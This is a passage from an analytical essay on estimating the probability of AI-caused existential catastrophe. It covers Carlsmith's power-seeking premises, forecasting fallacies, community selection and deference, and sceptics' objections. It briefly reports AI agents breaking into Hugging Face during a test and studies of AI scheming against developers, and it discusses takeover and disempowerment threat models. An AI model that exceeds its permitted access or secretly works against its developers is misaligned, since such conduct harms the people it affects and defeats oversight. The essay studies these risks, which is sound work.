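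Another possible reference class is feared catastrophes that didn't happen. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls worrying when he was young about overpopulation, acid rain and the ozone hole, and later noticing that many of the direst predictions hadn't come true. Urbanisation, birth control and better food production had mostly dealt with overpopulation. He concluded that pessimists easily confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution".

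However, the ozone layer is recovering because governments took the warnings seriously and signed the Montreal Protocol. A low base rate for this class therefore partly reflects strong responses to some of the dangers, so it is a poor reason not to respond to the next one. Nielsen also thinks the world only just escaped a large nuclear war, so the class includes at least one very lucky result. For decades he expected unforeseen progress to make the worry about AI obsolete too, but by 2023 he thought the problem was getting rapidly worse.

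Sceptics also argue that societies and economies change slowly. In the pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute and METR, the median superforecaster gave a 0.35% chance that world energy consumption would double within one year before 2045. Many superforecasters cited the low base rate of such jumps and the difficulty of building so much so fast. This reasoning works well for predicting next year's energy use, and most people who forecast sudden change are wrong.

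But a trend can break if the conditions behind it change, for example if power stations no longer need human workers to build them. A solar panel already repays the energy used to make it within a year or two. If machines could build both the panels and more machines, energy production could in principle double very quickly. The superforecasters' base rate is weak evidence about whether such machines will exist. Economic growth was also far slower before the industrial revolution than after it, so a forecaster in 1700 who extended the trend would have missed the acceleration.

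The concerned forecasters use the class of species that encountered a more intelligent one, which gives a much higher base rate. Most of the largest mammals in Australia and the Americas died out after humans reached those continents, although scientists still argue about how much climate contributed. Chimpanzees survive, but their fate depends largely on people. Unlike the other classes, this one includes an agent that is better than its neighbours at getting what it wants.

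Carlsmith takes this comparison seriously but calls it "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring dominance. Humans also got their power partly from accumulated culture and technology, without which an individual human might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Above all, people choose how to train AI systems and what to let them do, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

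A forecaster doesn't have to rely on one class. Suppose someone thinks AI is 90% likely to behave like an ordinary technology, with a risk of 0.1%, and 10% likely to behave like a new dominant species, with a risk of 50%:

(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 50%) ≈ 5.1%

Nearly all of the 5.1% comes from the second class. If that class had a weight of 1% instead of 10%, the answer would fall to 0.6%. Lowering the risk for ordinary technology from 0.1% to 0.01% would barely change it. So a sceptic who defends a very low estimate this way has to be very sure that AI won't be like a new species, and that requires an argument about AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think no reference class helps much here, would presumably say that the weights are guesswork too.

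### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report, written at Open Philanthropy, is probably the best-known attempt to estimate the risk step by step. It considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith asked how likely it was that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power in ways nobody intended.

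He divided the question into six premises, and each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true. The table also gives the median answers of superforecasters who later assessed the report, and those of two of its reviewers: Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Garfinkel | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
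| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 15% | 75% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
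| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 75% | 95% |
| Overall risk by 2070 | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 30% |

Carlsmith's first two premises multiply to 52%, so he thought it slightly more likely than not that people would have both the ability and the incentive to build advanced AI. The third premise reduces this to about 21%, the fourth to 13.5%, the fifth to 5.4% and the sixth to 5.1%. His 40% for the fifth premise, which may look high on its own, applies to a world in which AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, and people have failed to prevent it despite earlier warnings.

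He told readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he entered low and high probabilities for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate was now above 10%. Because the estimate is the product of the premises' probabilities, modest changes to several of them can double it. Raising each of the first five by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46%, would be enough.

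Larger disagreements multiply in the same way. Suppose two people accept all of Carlsmith's numbers except those for the third and fifth premises. One gives 20% for each of these two, and the other gives 70%:

0.65 × 0.80 × **0.20** × 0.65 × **0.20** × 0.95 ≈ 1.3%

0.65 × 0.80 × **0.70** × 0.65 × **0.70** × 0.95 ≈ 15.7%

Neither person gave an extreme answer, yet one total is 12 times the other. Garfinkel's and Lifland's answers are a real example. They never differ by more than a factor of five on a single premise, but because Lifland's answer is higher on all six, his total is about 74 times Garfinkel's.

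Changing the probabilities of the premises can lower Carlsmith's estimate much more than it can raise it. Someone who was certain of the third and fifth premises, and agreed with him about the rest, would get 32%, about six times his estimate. Someone who thought either premise was nearly impossible could get an estimate thousands of times lower than his. This helps explain why estimates can differ by many orders of magnitude among sceptics but not among worried people.

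### What the reviewers and superforecasters thought

Open Philanthropy asked outside researchers and people already working on AI risk to review a draft. Twelve reviewers agreed to publish their estimates, which ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's at least 77%, with a median between 2% and 3.5%. Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because he gave the third premise a 0.1% chance and the fifth 0.5%, which together divide the result by 200,000.

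Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, $231,000 to have superforecasters assess the report. Good Judgment recruited 21 of them, according to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much lower ones for the last three.

The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiply to about 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. So they thought it more likely than he did that people would have strong reasons to build powerful systems that are hard to make safe. But their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. They seem to have expected people to prevent large disasters, or at least recover from them. They also gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, so part of the gap comes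 from different values, or from different readings of the sixth premise.

The superforecasters' medians for the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the overall risk was 1%. Because these are medians, the mismatch doesn't show that any superforecaster was inconsistent. They also answered a question without the six steps, giving a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. They thought AGI by 2070 was 40% likely, so that scenario alone contributes 2.4 percentage points to the risk by 2200. That question covered 130 more years and didn't require the AI to seek power, so the higher number isn't necessarily due to leaving out the steps.

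Carlsmith said afterwards that he had moved only a little towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was.

### Do more stages produce a lower answer?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided the contest for the Republican nomination into six stages and gave Donald Trump, who went on to win, a 2% chance. Yudkowsky, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, used this forecast as an example of a general mistake, listing enough stages to make almost anything look improbable. Any six stages given 50% each multiply to 1.6%.

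One such event doesn't refute a 2% forecast, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Yudkowsky's case depends more on his account of how the mistake happens. He argues that people don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened, that they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, and that they tend to choose middling probabilities because 95% sounds arrogant. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his further warning that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Yudkowsky's "egregious example" was Kaufman's own multi-stage estimate of whether cryonics would work. Kaufman agreed that people could misuse the method.

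If a jar of jelly beans is equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue, the chance of drawing three blue beans in a row is 1/3, because once the first bean is blue, the others must be too. Multiplying 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 gives only about 4%, because it fails to revise the later chances after the first draw. Similarly, if Trump survived the first three stages, he was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances in the later ones should have gone up. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a prediction market that gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination in late March 2016 implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Many people would have called those numbers overconfident.

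AI risk could involve a similar hidden factor, such as how competently governments and companies handle dangerous technology. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they are competent. Each of four things that must go wrong has a 20% chance of doing so if they are, and an 80% chance if they aren't. Each failure then looks 50% likely, and multiplying the four gives 6.25%. The correct answer is more than three times as high:

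(0.5 × 0.2⁴) + (0.5 × 0.8⁴) ≈ 20.6%

Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities to avoid this error, but he admits that it may be hard to properly imagine that the earlier premises are true. He rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it in terms of avoiding catastrophe. These checks are weak, as he acknowledges, because he was already used to the six-premise version and tried to make his answers consistent.

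In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and thought even that was a bit low. He expected advanced AI to arrive sooner, alignment to be harder and the response to be less competent than Carlsmith did, and these disagreements explain most of the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and his 77%. But he also objected to treating only catastrophe as needing many conditions. He thinks survival needs many too, and that forecasters should try to reconcile the two accounts.

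A multi-step argument can give a high or low risk depending on whether it lists the steps needed for catastrophe or for survival. Someone who gives every claim a 50% chance would put the risk at 1.6% if six things must go wrong for catastrophe to happen. The same person would put it at 87.5% if three things must go right for survival, since the chance of all three is 12.5%.

In his review, Lifland made the related complaint that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular set of AI systems will disempower humanity. Lasting safety requires that no company or government ever deploys such a system, which sounds harder to achieve when one considers how many of them there may be. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state matters, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other problems, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

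Carlsmith replied to Soares that arguments differ in how many separate things they require. A forecast that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards get struck by lightning while a shark is eating them requires several unlikely events, so it would be a mistake not to multiply their probabilities. He thought AI catastrophe had at least two separate parts, since someone must build the AI and it must then defeat everyone. He also doubted that survival requires everything on Soares's list. For example, a research community that wasn't very competent could still solve an easy version of the alignment problem. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he added that not dividing a claim into parts can hide how much it requires.

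Carlsmith seems right that there is no neutral number of stages. But Soares's criticism suggests a useful test. A forecaster can estimate survival directly, with its own list of requirements, and see whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one of the lists needs more thought.

### Vivid stories and multiple routes

Sceptics worry about the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. "AI takes over a laboratory, makes a virus and kills everyone" can't be more likely than "AI kills everyone", but it may feel more believable because it explains how. Nielsen, who takes the risk seriously, warns that a plausible story isn't the same as a compelling argument. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own report. The future it describes seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected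 that such visions are generally wrong. He roughly included this doubt in his numbers.

A long argument also gives errors more chances to build up. Someone who overestimates each of Carlsmith's first five premises by a fifth will overestimate the total by a factor of about 2.5. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but someone who finds the overall story convincing may well err in the same direction on every premise.

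Worried people often answer that there are many routes to disaster, so it doesn't matter much if any particular story is wrong. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that listing many routes can inflate an estimate, just as listing many stages can reduce one. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a combined risk of about 40%. If the true chance of each is 0.5%, the total is only about 5%, but few people can tell 0.5% from 5% by intuition. The routes may also share a requirement, such as AI being able to act without people noticing, and they all fail if that requirement isn't met.

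Both mistakes came up in a dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone. He gave a 90% chance that people would build superintelligent agents, and 30% that ordinary training would fail to align them. If it did fail, there was a 30% chance that better methods would fail as well. He then gave 40% for people not shutting the AI down after a near miss, and 80% for it being able to defeat humanity:

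0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 2.6%

Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that this was the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had anticipated the charge and said he was explicitly assuming at each stage that the earlier ones had failed. Harms thought saying so wasn't enough. One reason to agree with Harms is that the blogger gave both alignment stages a 30% chance of failure, even though the failure of ordinary training would be evidence that alignment is hard. If the second figure were 60%, the total would double to 5.2%. If such a world were also worse at responding to near misses, and the 40% became 60%, the total would be 7.8%, which is three times the original estimate but still far below Yudkowsky's.

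The blogger had also defended his middling probabilities by taking "the outside view on each step". Harms parodied this by dividing the next hundred years into single years and giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each. That sounds reasonable for any one year, but it leaves only about a 37% chance of surviving all hundred, or a 63% risk. Harms doesn't endorse this calculation, but it shows that relying on a vague feeling of reasonableness about each step can give a very high answer as easily as a very low one.

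Harms also thought the five stages left out important routes, such as people slowly losing influence to AI without any attempt at takeover. The blogger had separately estimated the risk from deliberate misuse at 8%, about three times his 2.6% figure for misalignment, so quoting 2.6% as his P(doom) would leave out most of the danger he sees.

### Allowing for a mistaken model

Whatever method a forecaster uses, the reasoning may contain a mistake that the forecaster can't see. One can allow for this by combining the model's answer with a fallback, the probability one would give if the model turned out to be worthless:

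P(catastrophe) = P(model is sound) × model's answer + P(model is unsound) × fallback

Suppose one person's model gives Thorstad's 0.00002%, another's gives 99%, and each sees a 10% chance that the model is unsound. Their adjusted estimates depend on the fallback:

| Fallback | Starting from 0.00002% | Starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| 50% | 5% | 94.1% |

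The very low estimate rises at least 500-fold, and the final figure comes almost entirely from the fallback. The high estimate drops by only 5 to 10 percentage points, though the chance of survival rises from 1% to between 6% and 11%. Someone who held the high estimate would have to think their model was about as likely to be wrong as right to come down to around 50% with a 5% fallback. Modest doubt about one's own model is therefore enough to rule out an estimate of one in five million, but someone who was nearly certain of doom would still be very worried.

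Extreme probabilities aren't always unreasonable. When Thorstad's number came up in the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, one commenter argued that nothing is wrong with them in principle, because most of the millions of possible outcomes must be very unlikely. That is true of a lottery ticket, where everyone understands how the draw works and the model is very unlikely to be wrong. It is harder to be that sure about machines that nobody has built. The commenter also suggested being more hesitant about very low numbers in a chain of premises than about very high ones. A premise at 0.1% divides the total by a thousand, while one at 99.9% hardly changes it, so an unjustified low number distorts the total far more.

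People who accept all this can still disagree about which estimate to fall back on. A sceptic may think that if all the arguments about AI were worthless, the risk would be whatever the record of past technologies suggests, perhaps 0.1% or less. Harms thinks the expectation that humans will stay in charge also relies on assumptions, which unknown problems could undermine. On that view, doubt about the arguments is little comfort, because people would still be creating something more capable than themselves without understanding it. Few people would treat an even split between disaster and success as a neutral fallback for a new drug or a new kind of bridge. They would look at how earlier drugs and bridges had turned out, and doing the same for AI means choosing a reference class again.

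## How much depends on who joins and whom they trust?

A forecaster unsure which estimate to fall back on may look at what other thoughtful people believe. In AI safety circles, many of them put the risk at 20% or more. How much weight their agreement deserves depends on how they came to join those circles and how many of them worked out their own estimates.

### A worried community can form without persuading anyone

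Suppose 1,000 people read the case for AI risk and reach different conclusions. Some then join the community that works on the problem, and the more worried they are, the more likely they are to join:

| Credence in catastrophe | Readers | Share who join | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 2% | 9 |
| 5% | 350 | 4% | 14 |
| 20% | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| 60% | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 7.3% | 73 |

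The median rises from 5% among readers to 20% among members, and the mean from 8.2% to 25.7%, although nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who knew the joining rates could undo the distortion by dividing the number of members at each level by the joining rate for that level (for example, 9 divided by 2% is 450), but nobody knows the real rates.

The rates in the table are only illustrative, but the fourfold difference they produce is similar to the real gap between AI researchers' medians (5% and 10%) and the Summit's 25%. Selection alone could therefore produce a gap of that size, but it can't explain why 50 of the readers arrived at 60%.

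Temperament may play a part. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered more email, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the institute's report guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. These are only impressions. Also, nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters, who probably had to be diligent about forecasting tasks to earn that title.

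Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, illustrate how people join with an imagined computer science student who goes to a student society, reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discovers the online forums and decides on a career reducing the risks from AI. They look at web forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argue that the community's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a forum post can both contribute to research and introduce somebody to the field. Their account makes strong selection plausible, but they don't measure how strong it is.

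Employers may filter people further by favouring those they already know. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, says it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than "a random person from the internet". Friends of existing members probably agree with them more than strangers do.

### Who answers the surveys

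Suppose only 20% of AI researchers put the risk above 10%, but those researchers are three times as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey about the future of AI. Their share of the respondents would be:

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 43%

That is close to what AI Impacts found in 2023, when between 41% and 51% of respondents gave an answer above 10%. About one in seven of the people it invited took part, so the true share could be less than half the published one.

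A threefold difference seems too large, though. The organisers didn't spell out the topic in their invitations, so most people who ignored the email probably didn't know the survey would ask about extinction. If worried researchers were only one and a half times as likely to answer, a true share of 20% would show up as 27%. Some sceptics may also answer such surveys to register their disagreement, which would lower the result.

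### Are sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tests a different explanation, which tries to account for the sceptics' views. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They said how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Despite the paper's title, Field didn't ask them for a P(doom).

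In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users can control and switch off, while people in the other saw it as an agent that could develop drives of its own.

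Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it.) Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The difference looks bigger for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

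Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, so their worry could have led them to the research. The sample also included some safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme where Field did the study, who naturally know the terms and worry about the risk. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Their average on the off-switch statement was 1.29 out of 5, which is too low for any of the seven to have agreed. If all seven knew "scalable oversight", leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. That is still well below 41%, but it would be a percentage of fewer than 20 people.

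The survey also included a small experiment, which is better evidence about causes. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

A few minutes' reading may be too little, but the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had weeks to study the case and hardly moved either. Unfamiliarity may explain why some machine-learning researchers dismiss the risk without having looked into it, but not why sceptics who have looked into it still disagree.

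A sceptic could also reverse Field's argument. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than their colleagues about technical machine-learning topics such as Markov random fields, so perhaps people worry about AI because they don't know how it works. Field's data give weak and roughly equal support to both theories.

### Many estimates, few sources

It is often sensible to defer to people who have spent longer on a question. But if a hundred people defer to the same three, their hundred estimates contain little more information than three would. Suppose n people's estimates have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Averaging all the estimates is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

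n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between people's errors, ρ, is 0.3, ten people provide about as much information as 2.7 independent estimates, and a hundred people about as much as 3.3. Adding more people beyond that helps almost not at all, because the effective number of independent estimates can never exceed 1/ρ. Deference correlates people's errors, but so does reading the same few books, even among people who never ask each other's opinion.

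Deference can also build on itself. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be high or low, and each person has a private clue that is right two times out of three. People announce their conclusions in turn, without giving their reasons. If the first two both say "high", the third should say "high" even if her own clue points to "low", because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. A hundred people may say "high", but only the first two announcements carry any information, so the probability that the risk is high is 80%. An outsider who mistook the hundred for independent judges would be almost certain that they were right.

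This is called an information cascade. A pure cascade is unlikely here, because it needs fairly artificial conditions and rationalists usually give their reasons at length. But newcomers often hear that a respected researcher has a P(doom) of 50% long before they examine the reasons for it.

There is some evidence about whom people defer to, but it concerns when advanced AI will arrive rather than the risk of extinction. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports whom 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum said they deferred to most. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and each came up at least twice as often as any of the rest. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions,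 so someone who consulted all three would not have got three independent opinions.

Anyone could take part, so the 91 respondents may not be typical. They may also have overstated how much they rely on their own judgement, because it is flattering to say so, especially on sites where people prize independent thinking. A commenter suspected that several of the less popular people on the list deferred to the popular ones. If so, the survey understates how concentrated the sources are.

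Ben Garfinkel, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, argued against deferring too much to Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought that a decent number of people were more frightened than they needed to be, partly because they deferred to Yudkowsky or to others who had. He was especially concerned about new members, who may not realise how much opinions vary. He wanted people to still consider Yudkowsky's estimates, but to give them no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

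Garfinkel's evidence that people deferred too much was his own impression and some worrying anecdotes. After a long discussion in the comments, he wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

People can reduce the double counting by saying where their numbers come from. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke asks people to do this for timelines and suspects it would help with P(doom) too. In a footnote on the *Broad timelines* page, one forecaster says he usually gives something close to his independent impression, to avoid starting a cascade. But he finds it hard to separate that impression from other people's views, because he formed his own by talking to many people. The same must be true of most people who have worked in a small field for years.

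Sceptics rely on their peers too. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether people they trusted would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that participants might follow their friends for social reasons, or might reason that if careful people have changed their minds by 2030, some surprising evidence must have turned up. The institute thinks the second explanation is more likely but hasn't tested it. Either way, the other side will struggle to persuade someone who listens only to people they already trust.

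### Friends, identity and motivated reasoning

Many AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends and partners who work in the same few offices. Transformer warns that people in such a bubble can mistake groupthink for truth. A member who came to believe that the risk was only 0.1% might lose the reason for their career and the basis of many of their friendships.

That makes motivated reasoning likely, but no one has measured how far it shifts people's estimates. The community doesn't seem to enforce a particular number, since the 44 researchers Bensinger surveyed in 2021 gave estimates from about 2% to 98%. Social pressure might instead set a minimum, so that members can argue freely about 10% versus 90% but would feel awkward saying 0.01%. The lowest answer at the Summit was 5%, which fits this theory and selection equally well.

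Rationalists also admire people who change their minds in public, which should weaken the influence of group identity. Scott Alexander told his readers that he had lowered his estimate because of the 2022 tournament, but he remained worried. A better test would be how the community treats a prominent member who decides that the risk is negligible.

Identity could affect the evidence as well as the estimates. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. They compare these studies to ape-language research fifty years ago, when scientists who wanted a result read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Most of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected AI to be dangerous. The critics take the risk seriously and want more rigorous experiments, so their complaint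 is hard to dismiss as hostility.

Group feeling can also make outsiders too sceptical. Naomi Saphra, a machine-learning researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be as wary of the field as of someone trying to convert them to a religion. People who react that way may never read the arguments, in which case they have no better reason for a low estimate than some newcomers have for a high one.

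### Jobs and money

Much of the field depends on a few donors who believe in the danger. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer, an outlet it also funds. Scientific American reports that Coefficient Giving has also helped fund AI Impacts, which runs the large surveys of AI researchers. A safety researcher who concluded that the risk was tiny would probably have to find another job, and a grant-maker who reached the same conclusion might have to admit to wasting a lot of money.

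However, people held these beliefs before there was much money in them. Yudkowsky founded MIRI about 25 years ago, and the field was small and obscure for years afterwards. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded it heavily through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when his company went bankrupt later that year. Ahmed and colleagues, who criticise the field's influence, observe that the community remained strong afterwards. Funding probably has more effect on which beliefs people can build a career around than on whether they hold those beliefs in the first place.

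Open Philanthropy has also funded research whose results don't support its own views. It paid for the 2023 collaboration and the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report, and superforecasters gave low estimates in both. This suggests that it wasn't looking only for alarming numbers.

AI companies can have incentives to understate or overstate the risk. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be face "a much, much lower bar" internally than claims about its downsides. But executives can also gain from talking about catastrophe if it makes their product sound powerful and suggests that a responsible company had better build it first. So it is hard to tell from a chief executive's P(doom) whether incentives have raised or lowered it.

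Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, goes much further than Transformer. He presents the study of existential risk as a mixture of science fiction, quasi-religious longing and the interests of the technology industry. He traces real connections between these, but he doesn't estimate how much any of them changed people's beliefs, and beliefs they influenced could still be correct.

### What the origins of a belief can tell us

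The existence of a community worried about AI extinction is weak evidence in either direction. If the danger were real and the arguments for it were good, the people they convinced would gather, make friends, set up organisations and look for funding, much as people who worry about disease gather in public health.

To see how weak, suppose such a community would form with a probability of 95% if AI were going to cause a catastrophe and 80% if it weren't. For someone who started at 5%, learning that the community exists would raise the estimate to:

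(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 5.9%

This person might learn slightly more from the community's size or its median, but only if they could separate the effect of good arguments from the effects of recruitment and deference. None of the studies above does that. One way would be to ask thousands of people for their estimates before they had read much about AI risk, then follow those who joined the community and those who didn't.

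The groups with low estimates are selected too. Superforecasters earned their title on short-range questions, where expecting little change is usually right. A superforecaster who became convinced that AI would kill everyone might well have left forecasting to work on AI safety, and would then count as a concerned expert. Suppose an AI company hires from the same 1,000 readers as before, at rates that fall from 10% among the least worried to 8%, 4% and then 2% among the most worried. It ends up with 80 employees whose median estimate is 1%. Real companies are more mixed, because some people, like Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, take jobs there to make AI safer.

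How a belief arose matters most to people who are relying on the believers. Learning that supporters of the case for AI risk share houses doesn't refute it for someone who has studied it and found it convincing. But someone who raised their estimate from 5% to 15% only because the community's median was 20% should go most of the way back to 5%. Nothing about how the community formed would justify a further drop to 0.1%.

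## Why do sceptics doubt that advanced AI would seek control?

People who have studied the case for AI risk and still give low estimates must doubt at least one of its steps. Many doubt the early ones, which concern what advanced systems would want. The basic argument is that AI systems will pursue goals over long periods (step 1), that some of them will have goals their makers didn't intend (step 2), and that those systems will seek power (step 3). An objection to one step can remove only the part of an estimate that depends on that step, so someone who sees several routes to disaster may accept a good objection and still be worried.

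*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) collects many of the objections. Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, so she isn't a sceptic in the usual sense, but she doesn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Useful systems need not be single-minded

In theory, the most dangerous kind of AI is a utility maximiser, which always takes the action that scores best on a fixed measure of how good outcomes are. Almost any resource could raise its score a little, so it has some reason to seek control of almost everything. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people would still compete for energy if either project could fail for lack of it.

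No real system can be a perfect maximiser, because it could never finish the calculations. Grace describes a range of thermostats, from an ordinary one, through one that cleverly operates the windows, to one that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. She thinks many useful systems could stay well short of that extreme. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of simple rules about where to move its body in each situation. It wouldn't look for strange new ways to get a tidy house, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded.

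Customers might prefer AI systems that pursue goals less single-mindedly, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. If a single-minded system with slightly wrong goals does great damage, weaker versions will probably do less damage first, and their owners will notice. Grace admits that this gives companies only part of the incentive they need, because some of the harm falls on other people. Companies would therefore probably build more single-minded systems than is good for society.

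Some theorists expect AI systems to become more single-minded on their own, because a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to correct them. Grace doubts that the corrections would always work. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that it is confused about oranges and pears and decides to like them equally, its preferences are still circular.

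The strength of this objection depends on what people ask AI to do. A system can drive across town by doing what drivers usually do. But to cure a disease that no doctor can cure, or win an election against a party with equally good AI, it has to find methods that nobody gave it. Money, influence and computing power would help with many such tasks, and a system that is good at finding plans that work can find ones that involve getting them, even if it isn't a maximiser.

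Three months before ChatGPT came out, Grace described one hopeful scenario in which people mostly wanted systems like GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. That scenario looks less likely now that companies also build agents, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. But an agent that works through a task is still very different from a system that would acquire vast resources to pursue its goal.

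This objection mainly affects one part of Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate, the 80% chance that people will have strong incentives to build systems that plan and act for themselves. Cutting that chance to 40% would halve the estimate. To get the estimate below 0.1% with this objection alone, a sceptic would have to cut the 80% to less than 1.6%, which requires great confidence about what every company and government will want from AI.

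### How close do an AI's values need to be?

Developers may never align an AI perfectly, but they may not need to. People's values differ, and few people would call it a catastrophe if somebody else's values shaped the future. Grace infers that a range of values close to one's own would be good enough, and that an AI's values might fall within that range.

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. If a description of what people care about left out only boredom, for example, the future that best fit it might be the same perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might do that, but an image generator trained on many photographs almost never does. She suspects that an AI that learned her values as well as existing systems have learned faces might carry them out better than she does.

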